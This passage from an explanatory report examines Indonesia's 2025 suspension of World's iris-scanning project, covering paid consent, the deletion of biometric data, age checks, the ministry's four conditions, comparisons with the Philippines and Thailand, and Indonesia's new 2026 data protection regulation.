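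Biometric Update described concerns that the payments attracted people on low incomes who might not know that an iris pattern is permanent, or what a company might later do with it. Unlike a password, an iris can't be replaced if its data is stolen. Derry Wijaya, a data scientist at Monash University Indonesia, called the practice "data colonialism", Dhanya reported. Wijaya argued that companies collect data in developing countries to train AI systems for use mainly in rich ones.

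The evidence for that charge is mixed. In its Indonesian statement, the company said the iris code had a single purpose, to show that someone is unique. Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025) reports that in Brazil the company told the news agency Agência Mural that it used scans to train identity-checking systems and meant to sell the technology to others. The consent forms that the Bavarian regulator examined made the use of raw images for product development a separate choice. Product development is narrower than training AI in general, but it goes beyond checking for duplicates. Anyone who heard only the Indonesian explanation would not have known everything they might be agreeing to.

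There is a serious case for letting adults make this trade. People accept money for tiring and dangerous work, and those who refuse the tokens are no worse off than before. A ban on payment would deny several days' income to a driver who understood the bargain and wanted it, while wealthier people could still join for other reasons. The foundation stressed in Bavaria that the project was voluntary. Low digital literacy is a reason to explain the product better, and it need not mean that poor people are incapable of deciding.

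Two other regulators rejected paid consent for iris scans. On 11 February 2025, the day World launched in Indonesia, Tools for Humanity came under a Brazilian order prohibiting any financial compensation for iris data, Global Voices reported. The Philippine privacy commission later found that the payments amounted to undue influence, because consent given for the lure of compensation "ceases to be a genuine expression of choice", according to Fox Rothschild's *Philippines Data Protection Authority Biometric Data Is Not for Sale* (2025). It also found the company's privacy notice incomplete. World responded that a "sudden change in interpretation" undermined the certainty investors needed, according to Biometric Update's *World to appeal Philippine order to stop collecting biometric data*. That is a fair complaint about regulatory predictability, but it does not address whether people consented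 freely.

The Philippine rule is too broad if it means that payment always invalidates consent. People routinely choose to do things for money that they would not otherwise do. Payment becomes a stronger objection when the person cannot assess the risk or reverse the decision. World had problems with both. Guo and Renaldi documented poor explanations in detail in their field-test interviews, but the evidence for the 2025 queues is thinner and consists mostly of commentators' concerns about literacy.

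Withdrawing consent was also difficult. When the Bavarian regulator examined World App, the deletion screen listed the iris code as something users could not delete. From 2 April to 8 May 2024, the foundation offered a way to remove it. The foundation then moved to shares and said it no longer had anything it was obliged to delete. It had a practical reason to resist deletion, since someone who erased their code could sign up again, collect another payment or return to a website that had banned them. But Indonesian law lets people withdraw consent. If World refused to erase the shares, it was asking people to sell their iris data permanently despite that right.

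Children's consent is a simpler issue, because a child cannot consent alone. World's terms set a minimum age of 18, but the Bavarian regulator found that users confirmed their own age in the app. A 15-year-old in West Java had got past this check. The ministry was right to ask about it, since a user's own confirmation of age does not show that a parent agreed.

### A data protection law without its authority

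The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, responded partly by urging people to become more technologically literate, VOI reported. Critics thought the state had shortcomings of its own. Suhenda reported that the absence of a long-promised data protection agency had made the problem of poor digital literacy worse. The Personal Data Protection Law calls for an independent authority that can hear complaints, inspect systems, summon experts and impose sanctions. In May 2025, almost seven months after organisations became fully subject to the law, officials were still discussing the draft presidential regulation that would create the authority.

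Komdigi therefore handled the case itself, which it had legal grounds to do. DLA Piper explains that, under older regulations, the ministry largely keeps its authority over data in electronic systems until the agency begins work. The agency had no opening date, so waiting for it would have left the Orb scans unsupervised.

The arrangement still put one ministry in an awkward position, because it had registered World's service and also decided whether the company's use of data was lawful. The government it belonged to had signed an agreement with the company in March to promote Orb manufacturing. An independent authority would have had less reason to protect an earlier decision or consider the investment, and it could also have investigated the ministry's own handling of personal data.

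Bavaria's specialist regulator opened its investigation in April 2023, inspected the companies' premises that September, sent the foundation two draft decisions and answered its objections in detail. Even so, its decision covered data only up to December 2024 and left a full technical examination of the split system for later. Komdigi reached a conclusion within six weeks of the freeze. It could rely on other regulators' work, but the universities' role was new and needed checking. Without an independent authority, Indonesians had to trust that the ministry had the expertise and impartiality to check it.

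## The June 2025 decision and what followed

On 16 June 2025, six weeks after imposing the suspension, Komdigi announced that it would continue. VOI's *Komdigi Still Closes World Access* quotes the ministry's statement, in which Alexander Sabar called the sanction a preventive measure against the risks of collecting iris data.

In May the ministry had accused two Indonesian companies of registration offences. In June it also found fault with the handling of personal data and named Tools for Humanity. Investortrust reported that the technical audit concluded that Tools for Humanity and PT Sandina Abadi Nusantara had not fully aligned their documents, systems and operating procedures with the Personal Data Protection Law. Tools for Humanity had also failed to meet basic administrative duties as a registered operator. PT Terang Bulan Abadi, the unregistered company at the centre of the May order,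 does not appear in the press accounts of the June decision.

The ministry's statement, as the press reported it, did not specify which documents or systems were "not fully aligned." The phrase could describe anything from a missing document to unlawful storage of half a million people's iris data, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breaches were.

Sabar also said the ministry had received reports that the company targeted vulnerable groups: children and teenagers, elderly people, people with disabilities, people with low digital literacy and those in remote areas. The ministry did not present these reports as results of the audit. The 2021 field tests support part of the charge, since they reached villagers with little experience of the internet and at least one 15-year-old. The evidence for 2025 is weaker. Pensioners stood in the queues, but that does not prove anyone singled them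 out, and the known sites were in and around Jakarta rather than in remote areas.

### The four conditions

*Indonesia Suspends World ID Platform, Demand Deletion of Indonesian Iris Data* (Raidi, 2025) lists the four obligations the ministry set. The press accounts mention no deadline or method of inspection, though some of the obligations would be hard to verify.

The company had to stop collecting iris scans and stop processing those it already had, including "hashed" data. Officials can check that scanning has stopped by visiting the sites, but it is harder to check that processing has stopped. The ministry presumably used "hashed" to mean the iris codes or the shares into which World splits them. An ordinary cryptographic hash function turns data into a short string that nobody can practically reverse, and changing one digit of the input changes the whole string. Two scans of the same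 eye often differ slightly, so World could not use such hashes to find repeat sign-ups.

World compares each new sign-up with the earlier ones, so a scan abroad also processes Indonesian data unless the company has excluded that data from the comparison. A strict reading would require the company to erase the shares altogether, because Indonesian law counts storage as processing.

A volunteer scanned in Bekasi could try signing up again in a country where World still operates. If the system rejected the volunteer as a duplicate, it would still be using the old scan. Acceptance would not prove that the company had deleted the scan, because it could have kept a copy and switched off the comparison.

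The company had to permanently delete Indonesians' iris codes and other encrypted biometric data "stored on user devices". If that phrase applies to the whole obligation, it covers only the copies on people's phones. The company could erase these through an app update, and inspectors could check a sample of phones with their owners' permission. The update would not reach phones that stayed offline or backups that users had made.

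Wiping every phone would not delete the shares held by universities and other third parties. These are the copies World uses to recognise people, and users cannot delete them by removing an app. To verify that the shares had been deleted, the ministry would need deletion records from the organisations holding them and a way to inspect those organisations' backups.

The ministry might need to verify deletion thoroughly at only one holder, because destroying one indispensable share is as effective as destroying them all, provided no backup survives. In the four-digit example used earlier, if the first organisation destroys its row, the second still has 4, 8, 6 and 2, but those numbers fit every possible iris code equally well. If World's current version can recover a code with a share missing, more holders would have to delete theirs.

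An order to delete iris codes and data on phones also does not clearly cover the images of faces and bodies from the field tests.

The company had to reform its data governance, security and operating procedures, and guarantee that it would not process children's data. That guarantee is stricter than the Personal Data Protection Law, which allows such processing with a parent's consent. World had relied on users to confirm their own age. A dependable check would probably require looking at an identity document, which is awkward for a project that promises to verify people without learning who they are. Staff could inspect the document without copying it, and the ministry could test them by sending in supervised teenagers. But better age checks would not identify the children World had already scanned, because their records would contain only the false age they gave.

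The company must comply with all national rules before resuming, including the registration duties from the May dispute. This condition has no obvious end point, so the company could correct a certificate and still not know whether the ministry would consider it compliant. The condition gives officials useful leverage over a company whose local arrangements they do not fully understand, but it also lets them prolong a "temporary" suspension indefinitely.

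As reported, none of the four conditions deals with payment, although officials had asked about it in May. If World met all four, it could in principle return to Bekasi and offer tokens for scans again.

### A suspension, with no reported fine or block

Investortrust's article describes a continued suspension, with a way for the company to return. It mentions no fine, no permanent ban and no order to internet providers to cut off the app, although its headline said that Indonesia "blocks" World App. Biometric Update also used that word in its headline.

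The ministry explained the difference between suspending a registration and blocking an app four months later, when it suspended TikTok's registration. TikTok had supplied only part of the data the ministry wanted about livestreams during the August 2025 protests. Sabar said that suspending a registration "differs from application access termination", and Indonesians could still use TikTok (Febiola, 2025, *Indonesia Ensures No TikTok Access Restriction for Citizens Despite Suspension*). By the same logic, suspending World's registration would not on its own have stopped people who already had World App from opening it.

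The ministry is willing to block services. In February 2026, Sabar told parliament that it had blocked three unregistered platforms after they ignored repeated notices, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Govt Blocks Three Private Tech Platforms Over Failure to Register as PSEs* (2026).

TikTok got its registration back after one day. Kuniawan (2025), in *Indonesia lifts TikTok's registration suspension after company accepts data request*, reported that the ministry lifted the suspension once the company agreed to provide the data. TikTok had many millions of Indonesian users and only had to meet one demand. World had much less bargaining power, and the ministry wanted it to delete data, rebuild its procedures and comply with every applicable rule.

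### The company's response and World's status since

Tools for Humanity does not appear to have published a reply to the June decision. Investortrust reported only the earlier position of Adrian Ludwig, the head of information security, and Wafa Taftazani, the Indonesian general manager, that World's data practices met global privacy standards. The company had promised after the May freeze to correct any shortcomings, but in the wording Coin360 published, the promise covered only its "permits" and did not commit it to deleting anything.

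The company's earlier statements suggest its best defence would have been to argue that, because people held their own encrypted copies, wiping phones would take data away from the people the order was meant to protect. This is a reasonable objection to the wording about devices, but it does not apply to the shares, which users do not control.

As of early December 2026, no known public record shows that Komdigi has lifted the suspension or revoked the certificate, or that World has resumed scanning in Indonesia. It is also unclear whether the company appealed or deleted any Indonesian data. The last confirmed status is a suspension with conditions, which the ministry announced on 16 June 2025.

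World has kept expanding elsewhere, and in October 2026 it released its World ID app in more than 150 countries, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Even if Indonesia is one of them, this would not mean scanning had resumed there, because the app's "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb.

### What the Philippines and Thailand did differently

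The Philippine privacy commission ruled on paid consent, which Komdigi's conditions did not address. The commission found a defect that new paperwork could not fix. Tools for Humanity said it would appeal, and the ruling gave it a specific finding to contest.

The case also shows the value of separating the regulator from the rest of government. The Philippine technology department had been testing World App in an emerging-technology programme, and its secretary, Henry Aguda, thought it was promising as a defence against deepfakes and bots. The privacy commission is attached to the department for policy coordination but makes its own decisions. Aguda said the department respected the commission's order, according to BitPinas' *DICT, Tools for Humanity React to NPC Order*.

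Thailand brought in criminal investigators. On 30 January 2026, its justice and digital economy ministers held a joint briefing with the Department of Special Investigation (DSI), which handles major criminal cases. The DSI's *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026) describes the subject as iris scanning "to collect sensitive personal data". The briefing does not establish guilt, but an investigation of this kind can examine what individuals did with the data, whereas suspending a registration certificate affects only a company's permission to operate.

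### Indonesia's new data protection rules

Indonesia has since written much more detailed rules. On 16 July 2026, President Prabowo Subianto signed Government Regulation 33 of 2026, which implements the Personal Data Protection Law. The government did little to announce it. Copies began circulating among lawyers in late August, and the regulation was still not on the State Secretariat's website when the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia wrote about it. Breaches become punishable on 16 January 2027, according to the firm's *PDP Law Updates* (2026).

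Several of its 225 articles would bear directly on World if it came back. PPC Land's *Data controllers face 2% revenue fines under Indonesia's new data rules* (2026) goes through them in detail:

- **Consent.** It must be free, conscious, specific and unambiguous, and the controller has to be able to prove it. Accepting terms and conditions is not enough. World would find this hard to satisfy for any 2021 data it still holds, because the link to its consent form reached the app only late that year.
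- **Withdrawal.** Once a person withdraws consent, the controller must stop processing within 72 hours. If World relied on consent to keep the shares, it could no longer treat them as permanent.
- **Risk assessment.** A controller must assess the risks before it processes biometric data, works on a large scale or uses new technology. World does all of these.
- **Transfers abroad.** The destination must protect data as well as Indonesia does, or the controller must have binding safeguards in place. Consent can replace these only for occasional transfers involving a limited number of people, which hardly describes 500,000 scans.

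PPC Land's summary includes no rule against paying for consent. An Indonesian regulator could still argue, as the Philippine commission did, that paid consent is not freely given.

The sanctions are also better suited to a case like World's. They include a written warning, a suspension of processing, the erasure of data and a fine of up to 2 percent of annual revenue, and the regulator may impose any of them without a prior warning. It could therefore order World to delete iris data as a penalty, instead of making deletion a condition for unfreezing a certificate. The fine may be less of a threat to World than to an established business, since the project expects to earn its income later.

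The procedure would also improve on the June 2025 decision. The regulator must publish its sanction decisions, and the company has 14 days to object. If the regulator doesn't answer within another 14 days, the objection succeeds automatically. If the objection fails, the company can go to the administrative court.

All this depends on a data protection authority that does not yet exist. The regulation leaves 30 matters for the authority to settle, including how to verify a parent's consent and which countries protect data adequately. On 4 November 2026 a Komdigi official, Muchtarul Huda, said the presidential regulation creating the authority was in its final stage and had gone to the president, according to Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026). The ministry had prepared a task force to manage the handover. The timing is uncertain,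 because the draft was already awaiting the president's approval when lawyers reviewed it earlier in the year.

The authority may be less separate from Komdigi than critics of the World case would like. Under the draft described in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates* (2026), it would report to the president through the ministry, though the ministry would not supervise its operations. Its first staff would come from the data protection unit in Komdigi's directorate general for digital space oversight, which Sabar led when it froze World's registration.
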